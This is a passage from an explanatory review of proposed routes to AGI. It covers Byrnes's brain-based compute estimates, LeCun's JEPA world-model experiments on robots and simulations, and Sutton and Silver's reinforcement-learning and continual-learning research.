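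Brain imaging gives the objection some support. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) cited papers that find similar activity in the brain's language areas and in language models, and argued that the two perform mostly the same computations. But two systems can learn similar representations in different ways, and Byrnes replied with a thought experiment that illustrates this. Suppose the visual cortex were a convolutional network, which looks for the same features everywhere in an image, and scientists knew only about simpler networks without that property. They would find similar features in similar layers and wrongly conclude that the designs matched.

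The reader also estimated that the language areas learn from perhaps a hundredth as much data as GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Byrnes would expect a gap like this if the brain has a better algorithm. The reader instead attributed it to size, because larger networks learn more from each example and the brain has far more connections. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary a network's size and learning algorithm independently, at a scale close to the brain's.

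### Other programmes based on the brain

Other researchers also draw on the brain but propose different designs. Jeff Hawkins, whose theory underlies the Thousand Brains Project, believes that each of the cortex's many small columns learns its own models of whole objects, organised by location, and that the columns settle on an interpretation by something like voting. Dileep George builds probabilistic models, with a structure based on brain circuits, that infer the likely causes of sensory input. In active inference, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, perception and action are both ways of reducing surprise. Agents act to bring about the observations they prefer, so these preferences play the role that a reward function plays in Byrnes's account.

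Byrnes expects Hawkins and George to accept most of his hypothesis about learning from scratch. He also thinks that they, like some of Friston's followers, would deny that language models and the language areas of the brain compute the same thing. Several active research programmes give the field more chances of finding a workable algorithm, but they also show that neuroscientists are far from agreeing on one.

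All this is capability research, because success would make AI more powerful. Byrnes wishes everyone would stop working out the details of the cortical algorithm until safety research is much further along, because he thinks those details help a lot with building AGI and very little with making it safe. He also complains that people who pursue alternatives to language models often describe their work in safety-sounding terms such as "controllability" and "robustness".

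### One gaming GPU

*Foom & Doom 1* gives four estimates of what would follow, all based on personal judgement rather than measurements of a working system.

| Quantity | Byrnes's estimate | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware to train and run human-level AGI | About one consumer gaming GPU | Rough counts of the brain's operations and stored information |
| Work between clear relevance to AGI and superintelligence | "Maybe 0–30 person-years" | A simple core algorithm, and an analogy with AlphaZero |
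| Calendar time between seeming irrelevance and superintelligence | 0–2 years | Little remaining work and short training runs |
| Arrival of superintelligence | "Probably 5 to 25 years" from 2025 | The speed of past advances, and his impression of current research |

The hardware estimate has the most explicit derivation, which appears in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. Byrnes assumes that each passes on at most about one signal a second and that each signal is worth one arithmetic operation, so

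10¹⁴ synapses × 1 signal per second × 1 operation = 10¹⁴ operations per second.

An Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming GPU released in 2022, can do about 8.3 × 10¹³ operations per second. Byrnes calls his figure a very conservative upper bound, because running an algorithm directly takes far less computation than simulating the hardware it evolved on. Similarly, a laptop needs far less computation to multiply two numbers directly than to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator as it multiplies them. He thinks running the algorithm directly might reduce the computation by a factor of 100, but he says he is giving that number without justification. He started from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose more cautious ranges reach 10¹⁷ operations per second.

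The card's memory must also hold what the AI knows. Byrnes compared the knowledge in language-related cortex with that in a language model, and first guessed that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The higher figure exceeds the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, although Byrnes says the correction makes little difference to his conclusion. One critic argued that the number of synapses matters more than the amount of useful information, and that a model with 10¹⁴ synapses would need about a hundred such cards to run at full speed.

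Byrnes gave 75 per cent odds that one gaming PC from 2023 would be enough for human-level AGI at human speed. The odds cover running the AI, not training it, and assume that engineers have spent about three years improving a known algorithm. For training, he observed that raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of the engineer's work. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, 20 years is about 6 × 10²² operations, which would take the RTX 4090 24 years. In *Foom & Doom 1* he suggests that training on one consumer GPU might take "many months". That is possible only if the true requirement is far below his upper bound, by roughly the factor of 100 he didn't justify.

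He listed several ways the hardware estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thought the most likely was that researchers would miss a principle the brain uses to save computation, and make up for it with scale. The first brain-like AGI might then need a large data centre. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* similarly expected that someone would use a big cluster to train a system that can automate much of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

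### Very little work and very little time

Byrnes's person-years estimate starts when the new kind of AI is clearly relevant to AGI, for instance because it does intellectual work that language models cannot. He thinks reaching this point would take most of the effort, since the AI wouldn't get human knowledge through imitation. AlphaZero also had to learn from scratch, and it needed little extra work to surpass the best human players. An AI with human-level understanding could become superhuman by adding neurons, running faster or combining what many copies had learned. If engineers got stuck, they could search 100,000 neuroscience papers for techniques the brain uses that they hadn't yet copied.

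The evidence from Go is mixed. By one commenter's reading, a version of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to better than the best between hours 15 and 40 of its training. But the same commenter estimated that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power, if the system were properly adapted to each amount. Chess and Go programs in general also took many years to pass through the human range. If one gaming GPU were enough for human-level AGI, the need for 300 of them would cause little delay. The person-years estimate therefore depends partly on the hardware estimate.

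Byrnes argues that anyone who expects slower progress must name something that would hold it back, and he can't think of anything. The commenter suggested inefficiency, because early versions might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain, and closing that gap could take years of research. Language models also have a simple core, yet they took years to reach their current level.

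The calendar estimate of 0–2 years also assumes that training from random weights to adult human level would take a couple of weeks. Byrnes expects AI to learn at least 100 times as fast as people, and thinks developers would use something like ten data-centre GPUs instead of a single gaming card. At the extreme, one training run could pass both thresholds in the same week. He doubts that deliberate caution would add more than a few months, which would leave safety researchers little time to study the new system.

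### Why the brain cannot supply a date

We can know that an algorithm exists without knowing when someone will find it. Byrnes defends the early end of his 5-to-25-year range by noting that only five years passed between the first large language models in 2018 and GPT-4 in 2023. He sets the upper end at 25 years because hard problems can stay unsolved for a long time. In the revised series, he adds that it might take more than 25 years or less than five.

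A common objection is that an industry with so much money at stake would already have found a much better algorithm. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with large potential profits. He offers a few counterexamples, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin, and notes that a million-dollar prize has not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. These cases show that valuable ideas can go undiscovered for a long time, but they don't suggest that this one will be found soon. Decades of failed attempts to explain the cortex are some reason to expect a longer wait.

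A commenter gave a better argument for an early date, based on the falling price of computation. They estimated that a training run using about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. Many more groups could then afford experiments at that scale. Even so, the commenter thought such considerations alone should not put the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25 per cent.

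## Experiments with learned world models

Researchers can already build small versions of what LeCun proposes, whereas nobody can yet write down the algorithm that Byrnes attributes to the cortex. LeCun's 2022 position paper describes a complete agent, including a cost module and guardrails to keep its plans within limits. Experiments have concentrated on the agent's world model, which LeCun named the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

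### Predicting an encoding instead of an image

A JEPA contains two main networks. The encoder turns an observation, such as a video frame, into a list of numbers, which is its encoding. The predictor takes an encoding and an action and predicts the encoding of the next observation. With oₜ for the observation at step t and aₜ for the action,

zₜ = Enc(oₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ = Pred(zₜ, aₜ)

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖².

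Here z is an encoding and ẑ is a predicted encoding. The loss L is the squared distance between the prediction and the encoding of what happened. Training adjusts the networks to reduce L, without requiring the model to generate the next frame.

Drawing the scene would mean predicting details that LeCun wants his model to ignore, such as moving leaves. If a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), a model trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting 0.5, a grey that never occurs. Language models avoid this problem by giving each possible token its own probability. This doesn't work for video because there are too many possible frames to list. LeCun (2025) therefore claims that generative prediction "only works for text and other discrete modalities".

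That claim is too strong in general, because many video generators now use diffusion, which produces one sharp possible future instead of an average of them all. AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) makes the milder claim that generative approaches "do not work well" for unpredictable sensor data. There is some evidence that training a model to reconstruct images hurts planning. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained a small JEPA with and without also requiring it to reconstruct the image. It succeeded at a block-pushing task 96 per cent of the time without the requirement and 86 per cent with it. They suggest that reconstruction makes the encoder store visual details irrelevant to control.

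Some uncertainty remains even when a model ignores detail. A cup near the edge of a table might fall or stay put, and a planner needs to account for both possibilities, but most JEPAs output a single prediction. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes a variant that represents several possible futures, though the variant's developers have tested it only in theory and in toy experiments.

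### How training prevents collapse

The loss has a useless solution, which researchers call collapse. If the encoder gives every frame the same encoding, the predictor can always be right and L falls to zero, but the encodings contain no information.

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) avoids collapse by using a second copy of the encoder to produce the targets. The copy's weights are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's weights, and training cannot directly adjust the copy to make its targets easier to predict. This works in practice, but Maes and colleagues point out that theorists have only a limited understanding of why. Other groups freeze an encoder already trained on images, which prevents collapse but also stops the encoder from learning to represent anything it missed in its original training.

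LeWorldModel adds a second term to the loss:

L = L_prediction + λ · SIGReg(Z).

Z is a batch of encodings, and SIGReg measures how far they depart from a bell-shaped spread in every direction. An encoder that gave every input the same encoding would score very badly. SIGReg projects the encodings onto 1,024 random directions and tests the values along each one. The weight λ is the only setting that needs much tuning, compared with six for PLDM, the closest earlier system.

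### Planning towards a goal

To use a JEPA for planning, a person gives it an image of the desired result. The encoder turns this image into a goal encoding, z_g, and the planner searches for the sequence of H actions that minimises

‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²,

where ẑ_H is the predicted encoding after the last action. Some systems use another measure of distance, but the principle is the same.

As an invented example, suppose each encoding has two numbers, the current encoding is (0, 0), the goal is (4, 2), and the predictor has learned that each action adds to the current encoding. The planner evaluates three plans of two actions each.

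| Plan | First action | Second action | Predicted end | Squared distance from goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 3) | 1² + 1² = 2 |
| B | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | 0² + 1² = 1 |
| C | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | 3² + 0² = 9 |

Plan B is best, and a planner could use it as it is. The usual procedure, the cross-entropy method, instead discards the worst plans and averages the rest. Averaging A and B gives a first action of (1.5, 1) and a second of (2, 1). These lead to (3.5, 2), at a squared distance of only 0.25. In the next round, the planner tries random variations on that average. In LeWorldModel's hardest searches, the planner tries 300 plans per round and keeps the best 30, for up to 30 rounds.

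The robot then carries out some or all of the plan, takes a new picture and plans again. Distance from the goal replaces the reward used in reinforcement learning, so the same model can pursue a new goal without further training. Someone still has to supply an image of the goal. This is easy when the goal is a cup on a plate, but it is hard to picture what image would represent a goal such as a successful business.

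### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

Assran and colleagues, including LeCun, trained V-JEPA 2's encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, without data on actions. The model learned to predict the encodings of patches missing from the clips. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm, along with a record of how the arm moved. The resulting system, V-JEPA 2-AC, controlled arms of the same type in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data.

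They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot actions, after fine-tuning Octo on data from the same collection. Each system attempted each task ten times in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
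| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Twenty attempts give only rough percentages, but the differences with the cup are too large to plausibly be luck. The pick-and-place results also depended on the researchers, who had in effect already divided the task into parts. They supplied three images, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place, and the software moved from one to the next after a fixed number of steps.

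A second comparison tested LeCun's preference for encodings over pixels. Assran and colleagues adapted Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, to the same robot data and used it as the world model. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, so picking up and placing an object, which took 18 actions, required more than an hour of planning. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds per action, or about five minutes per attempt, and evaluated ten times as many plans. It picked up and placed the cup in eight attempts out of ten and the box in five, while Cosmos never succeeded with either. Both models grasped the box in 20 per cent of attempts. But nobody had reported using Cosmos to control a robot before, and a generator designed for robot control might have done better.

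V-JEPA 2-AC was also sensitive to the position of the camera, and the researchers tried several positions by hand before they found one that worked throughout. Longer plans also caused problems. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and the predictions get worse at each step because the predictor works from its own earlier output. *GeoWorld* (2026), from a different group, also reports that long predictions degrade rapidly.

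LeCun's argument about compounding errors in language models therefore also applies to his own world models. The robot observes the scene again after each action, which corrects some of the accumulated error.

### A smaller model in simulated worlds

LeWorldModel showed that a JEPA can plan in simple settings without an enormous encoder. The model has 15 million parameters and trains on one GPU in a few hours. In the main test, a simulated task called Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. LeWorldModel succeeded in 96 per cent of trials, compared with 78 per cent for PLDM and 92 per cent for DINO-WM, which uses a frozen encoder trained on about 124 million images. The lead over DINO-WM is small given the variation between training runs. LeWorldModel has a bigger advantage in speed. It finishes a plan in under a second and up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM.

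It did worse than both rivals on the easiest task, moving a dot between two rooms. Maes and colleagues think this may be because SIGReg forces the encodings to spread out in many directions even when the world has little variety.

The researchers also borrowed a test from developmental psychology, in which infants look longer at events that seem impossible. They made objects in recorded trajectories suddenly jump or change colour, then measured how far the model's predictions were from what followed. The error rose sharply when objects jumped, but not significantly when they changed colour. The model had evidently learned that things in these worlds move continuously. But each world was very small, and the model had trained on thousands of recordings from it. The goals in Push-T were also at most 25 time steps away.

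### Longer plans

LeCun's 2022 paper proposed handling long tasks with a hierarchy in which higher levels make coarse predictions over long periods and lower levels work out the details. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, tried this with world models at two time scales. The slower model finds intermediate states on the way to the goal, and the faster one plans actions to reach them. A real robot arm, given only a picture of the finished scene, completed pick-and-place tasks 70 per cent of the time with the two-level planner and never with a single-level one. The software divided the task into parts itself, which people had done for V-JEPA 2-AC. On Push-T with goals 75 steps away, success rose from 17 to 61 per cent.

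In October 2026, AMI Labs published a more ambitious version, *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which gave each level its own encoder so that higher levels could ignore more detail. At each step, each level predicts twice as far ahead as the level below it. In one task, the system used images to steer a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. It succeeded 18 per cent of the time with one level, 39 per cent with two and 73 per cent with three, but only 63 per cent with four.

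The encodings in the maze experiment changed as LeCun had predicted. Higher levels discarded information about the robot's legs, whose movements are hard to predict far in advance, and kept its position in the maze. This separation appeared only when some parts of a scene changed much faster than others, and the object-manipulation tasks showed little of it. The three-level model did badly on Push-T, probably because the recordings were too short. It could use only 58 per cent of the training examples available to the single-level model.

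Zhang and colleagues also trained H-JEPA on video of real robots in varied scenes. This required an extra training term that makes the encodings reveal which action the robot took between two frames. They evaluated the resulting plans without running them on a robot. Planning also still takes a lot of computation, even though the hierarchy uses less than a single level. According to *WARP-JEPA* (2026), a follow-up from November, each level starts with between 25 and 800 action sequences and improves them over 30 to 90 rounds. The follow-up replaces these rounds with a network that proposes several plans at once, and uses the world model to select the best one.

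Another paper from October asks whether larger world models get better in a predictable way, as language models have. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. They found that the prediction error followed

L(C) = A · C^(α − γ ln C) + E,

where C is the amount of training computation and E is the error that would remain however large C became. A, α and γ are constants fitted to the results. Lower prediction error went with better planning, and on a real arm success increased with model size. Models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often opened it by accident. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026), a newsletter, treats RoboJEPA as AMI Labs' work, but the paper comes from Meta and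 academic groups in Montreal.

A scaling law makes larger JEPAs a less risky investment, because developers can estimate the benefit before paying for the training, but the law doesn't predict how they will perform on other kinds of tasks. The longest successful plans in these experiments are for mazes and tabletop manipulation, and none of these systems can work through a legal document, prove a theorem or design an experiment. French Tech Journal reports that Randall Balestriero, who worked on both LeWorldModel and H-JEPA, has applied the approach to financial data. That application goes beyond the physical world, but forecasting prices is still far from open-ended intellectual work.

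### World models that generate what people see

Many systems called world models do produce images. Google DeepMind's Genie generates environments that a user or an artificial agent can move around in. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, makes Atlas, a model that creates and reconstructs 3D scenes. Dreamer 4 learns to simulate a game such as Minecraft, and an agent is then trained inside the simulation by reinforcement learning. After training, the agent can act without the simulator, whereas a robot using V-JEPA 2-AC runs its world model before every move.

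Only some of these world models are meant as routes to AGI. LeCun wants JEPA to be the core of a system with human-level intelligence. When DeepMind announced Genie 3 in 2025, it called world models a stepping stone to AGI because agents could train in an unlimited range of simulated environments. That plan is closer to Silver and Sutton's experiential learning than to LeCun's planner. Dreamer 4, a method for training agents, could serve the same purpose. World Labs describes Atlas in *Research & Insights* as a model for "spatial intelligence" and offers it to people who want to build scenes for their own projects, which doesn't require any view about AGI.

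Success with these generators is therefore weak evidence for LeCun's prediction. It may even count against his claim that generative methods fail outside text, although their output can look convincing and still be physically wrong. Assran and colleagues complain that researchers often judge video generators for robots by visual quality and seldom by whether a robot can plan with them.

### Whether language models can learn physics

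LeCun's case for JEPA depends on the claim that a system cannot learn from text how the physical world works. The claim is most plausible for things people rarely write down, such as how far a gripper must open to fit around a particular box. But leading language models now also train on images and video, so this limit may not apply to them.

The V-JEPA 2 paper directly compares its model with models built around language. In one test, a system watches someone cooking and predicts their next action one second before it begins. A prediction counts as correct if the right action is among the system's first five guesses. Averaged over the actions, V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7 per cent and PlausiVL, an 8-billion-parameter system that uses a language model, scored 27.6 per cent. Even a V-JEPA 2 encoder with 300 million parameters scored 32.7 per cent. For this task, learning from video worked better than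 adding a much larger language model. However, the test covers only kitchens and a fixed list of actions, and V-JEPA 2's accuracy falls when it has to predict further ahead.

V-JEPA 2's results when paired with a language model to answer questions support combining the two approaches. The combined system got the best results among models of about 8 billion parameters on several tests, including 84 per cent on PerceptionTest, a general test of video understanding. It also set a record for its size on MVP, which is designed to stop models from relying on shortcuts, but scored only 44.5 per cent. The video encoder had trained without any language, yet it had learned something the language model could use to answer questions. LeCun's critics would expect this result if language models can absorb a better source of physical knowledge.

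Both comparisons date from 2025 and involve models far smaller than the leading multimodal systems of late 2026, so they can't establish what those systems understand about physics. Meta released three benchmarks alongside V-JEPA 2 that could help, including IntPhys 2, which tests whether a model can tell if a scene is physically possible. A high score from a current language model would weaken the practical case for replacing it, even if the model had learned its physics from video. For robots, it would be more useful if researchers gave a leading multimodal model and a JEPA the same arm, camera and unfamiliar objects, then counted the tasks each completes.

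## Experiments with agents that learn from their own experience

Silver and Sutton want agents that get better by acting, which the world-model planners did not do because they learned from recordings. Reinforcement learning has already produced such agents for games, some far better than any human player. It is much harder to know whether the same methods could work outside games, and few experiments address that directly.

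### Temporal-difference learning

Suppose a program is learning chess and its only reward is 1 point for winning. Without discounting, the value of a position, V(s), is the program's estimate of its chance of winning from there. Temporal-difference learning corrects this estimate after each move, before anyone knows the result of the game:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α[rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)]

The expression in brackets is the prediction error δ, and the step size α controls how far the estimate moves. Say the program values its position at 0.50, then captures a knight and values the new position at 0.70. There is still no reward, so with γ = 1 and α = 0.1 the old position's value becomes

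0.50 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.70 − 0.50) = 0.52.

The 0.70 is also an estimate and could be wrong. But real results correct the values of the last positions in each game, and over many games those corrections spread back to earlier positions.

Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned backgammon from its own experience in the early 1990s and came to play about as well as the best human players. Sutton told Patel that AlphaGo was in some sense a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon with a new search method.

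### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability p for each move and a predicted result v. A search then uses the rules to look ahead, concentrating on the moves the network rates highly, and arrives at better move probabilities, π. The program chooses moves for both sides this way until the game ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network to reduce

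L = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a),

where a stands for each possible move, plus a small penalty for large weights. The first term makes the predicted results more accurate. The second trains the network to pick out immediately the moves that it took a search to find. The next search starts from better suggestions, so it finds better moves still. This second term has the same form as the loss in language-model pretraining, but the examples to imitate come from the program's own search instead of from people.

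Sutton also told Patel, incorrectly, that AlphaZero used temporal-difference learning. DeepMind trained AlphaZero's value estimates on the final results of games, as the formula shows. This is practical when games finish quickly.

MuZero, from 2019, did not use the game's rules in its search. Instead, it learned a world model that encoded each position and predicted the next encoding, the reward, the value and the likely moves. Unlike a JEPA, which learns to match the encoding of what happens next, MuZero's model was trained only to predict rewards, values and moves. It played board games at least as well as AlphaZero and also learned 57 Atari games. It still needed a score and a working copy of each game to play in.

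DeepMind trained a separate MuZero for every game. Patel asked Sutton, on behalf of the philosopher Toby Ord, whether reinforcement learning can only teach one thing at a time. Sutton answered that DeepMind had not been trying to build a single agent for all the games, and that a person lives in one world, where chess and Atari are just different situations. But he conceded that "we're not seeing transfer anywhere" and that researchers have few automated ways to make learning in one situation help in another.

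These systems showed that an agent can become superhuman without human examples, and that one algorithm can learn several very different games. They also had advantages that are rare outside games. AlphaZero could quickly play tens of millions of games against an opponent that was always about as good as itself. The rules never changed, and every game had a clear result. By contrast, someone founding a company may wait ten years for one result, and people may disagree about what caused it.

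*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (DeepMind, 2022) turns the search for these algorithms into a game that an agent learns to play. The game starts with an array of numbers that represents the multiplication of two matrices. Each move subtracts a simpler array, which corresponds to one multiplication of ordinary numbers, and takes one point off the score. The agent tries to reach an array of zeros in as few moves as possible. For two-by-two matrices, the schoolbook method takes eight moves and the best known method takes seven. Any game that reaches zero gives a correct algorithm, so an incorrect algorithm can't earn a good score. Nobody has found a comparable game for writing a good history book or running a hospital.

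### The Era of Experience

Silver and Sutton call the period of AlphaZero the era of simulation and the period of ChatGPT the era of human data. They believe that in the second era the field gained generality but agents lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves, and that experiential learning can provide both. Their paper is a proposal that describes four changes from the chat assistants of the time. It reports no new experiments.

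An agent would learn from one long stream of experience, whereas chat assistants usually carry little or nothing from one conversation to the next and try to do well only in the current one. Because the agent would aim for longer-term results, it could recommend a step that helps only later.

Silver and Sutton also imagine agents that act on the world directly by operating computers through the same screens as people, running their own code, pointing telescopes and controlling robotic arms in laboratories. They see an early version of this in coding models that learn from what happens when their programs run.

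Rewards would come from measurements instead of human ratings. Silver and Sutton explain how such narrow signals could produce general ability by citing the hypothesis that a single reward may be enough, because achieving even a simple goal in a complex environment can require many skills. They proposed this hypothesis in an earlier paper with two colleagues. It doesn't cover how much experience an agent would need to learn those skills.

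Finally, agents would learn from experience how to reason instead of copying human reasoning. Silver and Sutton point out that an AI trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on human thought from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by making predictions and testing them. This is a good argument against a system that never tests its ideas, but it is weaker against a language model that can run experiments and train on the results, since that model would also have a way to correct what people taught it.

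### How OaK is supposed to work

Sutton has a more detailed design called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking towards a door until you reach it. Knowledge here means predictions about what will happen if the agent follows an option.

NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk he gave at the machine-learning conference in 2025, lists five steps by which the agent would build up abstract ideas. In his lectures Sutton shows a video of a baby playing with toys, which makes the steps easier to follow:

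1. The agent constructs a new feature, meaning something it can detect about its situation, such as a toy making a sound.
2. It sets itself the task of bringing that feature about, so the baby tries to get the sound again.
3. It learns an option that does this, perhaps shaking the toy until it rattles.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts the situation the agent will be in when the option ends.
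5. It plans with that model, treating "make the toy rattle" as one step instead of many small movements.

The agent would then build further features out of the ones it has, keep those that prove useful and repeat the process. An adult might eventually plan with steps as large as flying to another city. An OaK agent would work out for itself which large steps are worth having. AMI Labs' hierarchical world models also plan over several time scales, but people decide in advance how far ahead each level plans.

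The agent has to do all of this while it is in use, which the design doesn't yet make possible. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that Sutton said at MIT that OaK needs reliable continual learning and that "we don't have it yet". He gave this as the main reason he had no large-scale examples to show. Researchers also still need a good method for the first step, generating new features from old ones.

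Sutton has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to work on these problems. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, Sutton said that nobody in the field had learned a model and then planned with it, though he allowed that there might be a counterexample. MuZero did this, and so did V-JEPA 2 when it controlled a robot arm. Javed made the more accurate claim that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered for itself.

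Sutton estimates that superintelligent agents will take several decades, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). In the podcast, he hoped to have much better continual learning within a couple of years, which would complete one part of OaK.

### Networks that stop learning

The best evidence that continual learning is an obstacle comes from Sutton's group at the University of Alberta. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) showed that neural networks can gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network learns new material but loses the old.

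Their main test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats from houses. The network trained on 1,200 pictures, was tested on 200 others and then moved on to a new pair of objects. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so a falling score meant the network was getting worse at learning. The group also tested a task that kept adding new kinds of picture, and used reinforcement learning to train a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk.

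| Test | Ordinary training | Continual backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pairs, one after another | Up to 88% correct on early tasks; by the 2,000th, close to or below a simple linear model | No lasting decline over 5,000 tasks |
| CIFAR-100 pictures, with five new classes at a time until there were 100 | Ended 5% less accurate than a network retrained from scratch | No loss compared with retraining |
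| Ant, with the floor's friction changing every 2 million steps | Did well until the first change, then worse and worse | Little or no loss |
| Ant, with constant friction | Improved for about 3 million steps, then collapsed; failed every episode after 20 million | Kept improving for 50 million steps |

The last result is surprising because nothing in the ant's world changed. As an agent improves, it encounters different situations, so the data it learns from changes anyway.

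Inside the failing networks, many units had stopped responding to almost anything and others had become copies of each other. Continual backpropagation, the group's remedy, resets a few of the least useful units as training goes on. It tracks each unit's usefulness, u, with a running average:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output and each w is the weight on one of its outgoing connections. A unit with low u has little effect on the rest of the network. The algorithm gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the reset doesn't disturb what the network already does. In a layer of 512 units with a replacement rate of 0.00001 per step, one unit is reset about every 200 steps. In the ant experiments, the group combined the algorithm with a slight penalty on large weights, because otherwise the results depended too much on the exact settings.

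Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting plasticity needs some continuing source of randomness, but their own results are less clear. On ImageNet, a penalty on large weights was enough to keep the network improving for at least 5,000 tasks without added randomness. The penalty worked less well for the ant with constant friction, where it kept the weights so small that the agent could not settle on good behaviour.

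Researchers have since looked for other remedies and causes. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) reports that deep networks with only linear units don't lose plasticity, in theory or in experiments. But such networks can learn only linear relationships, so the paper seeks a balance between plasticity and the ability to represent more complicated relationships. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites work that attributes lost plasticity to dormant units, the curvature of the loss function and other causes, and researchers have not settled on one explanation.

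Dohare and colleagues did not test language models, because a systematic study would have required too many expensive training runs. In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, larger networks lost less plasticity, though even the largest lost some. The group notes that plasticity loss may not appear over a small number of tasks. These results are therefore consistent with self-distillation's success in teaching a language model three skills in turn, and a much longer sequence of skills would be a better test.

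Sutton proposes a separate remedy for catastrophic forgetting, which he calls "totally curable". Training typically uses one step size for the whole network, or adjusts it by a fixed rule. He wants the network to learn a separate step size for each weight. Most weights would then barely change in response to a new example, so existing knowledge would survive.

A cure would not necessarily favour Sutton's agents over language models. When Sequoia Capital's interviewers asked whether language models could use these algorithms, Javed said they could if developers trained a new model with them from the start. If he is right, language models could also gain the main advantage Sutton sees in experiential agents.

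### Learning how to learn

Silver's group at DeepMind asked whether a machine could discover a learning rule. People had written the temporal-difference rule and the loss for AlphaZero. Also in *Nature*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) replaced such formulas with a second neural network, the meta-network, which determines how an agent should change after each experience.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so its instructions are useless at first. Hundreds of agents learn by following them, each in its own environment. The researchers measure how well the agents do and calculate how to change the meta-network so that agents will learn better. Agents also make predictions that have no assigned meaning, and training determines how they are used. Some of these predictions came to signal that a large reward was approaching, much as a value function might.

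The researchers discovered the first rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games, then used it to train new agents in two collections of games that were not used to discover it. They discovered a second rule, Disco103, using all 103 environments together, and tested both rules on three further games, including NetHack, a complex dungeon game. Across these tests, the discovered rules beat the best existing algorithms or were competitive with them. The rules improved when the researchers used more environments, and more varied ones, to discover them. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2020 precursor, used only toy environments to find a rule that could also train agents on Atari games.

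This is some evidence that better learning algorithms can be found without a human insight, which matters for Byrnes's prediction as well as Silver's. But the rule contains no knowledge of any particular game, so each new agent still has to learn from scratch in an environment that provides a score. People also chose every environment in which the rule developed.

### What could teach general knowledge from nothing?

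Nobody has shown what environment and reward would lead an agent with no human data to general knowledge. Sutton told Patel that the reward can be anything, such as winning for a chess player or nuts for a squirrel. He would also reward the agent for understanding its environment better. That might encourage exploration, but an agent could keep learning about the pebbles in one field without learning any medicine or law.

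Sutton and Javed doubt that simulated worlds, though inexpensive, could be rich enough. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, if only because it contains other agents with equally complex minds. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. To generate artificial training data for it, engineers would first need to know what data it needs. One interviewer objected that several self-driving companies had trained their systems mainly in simulation and then adapted them to real roads. Javed replied that this took large teams who kept correcting the simulator, and that an agent should build and correct its own simulator.

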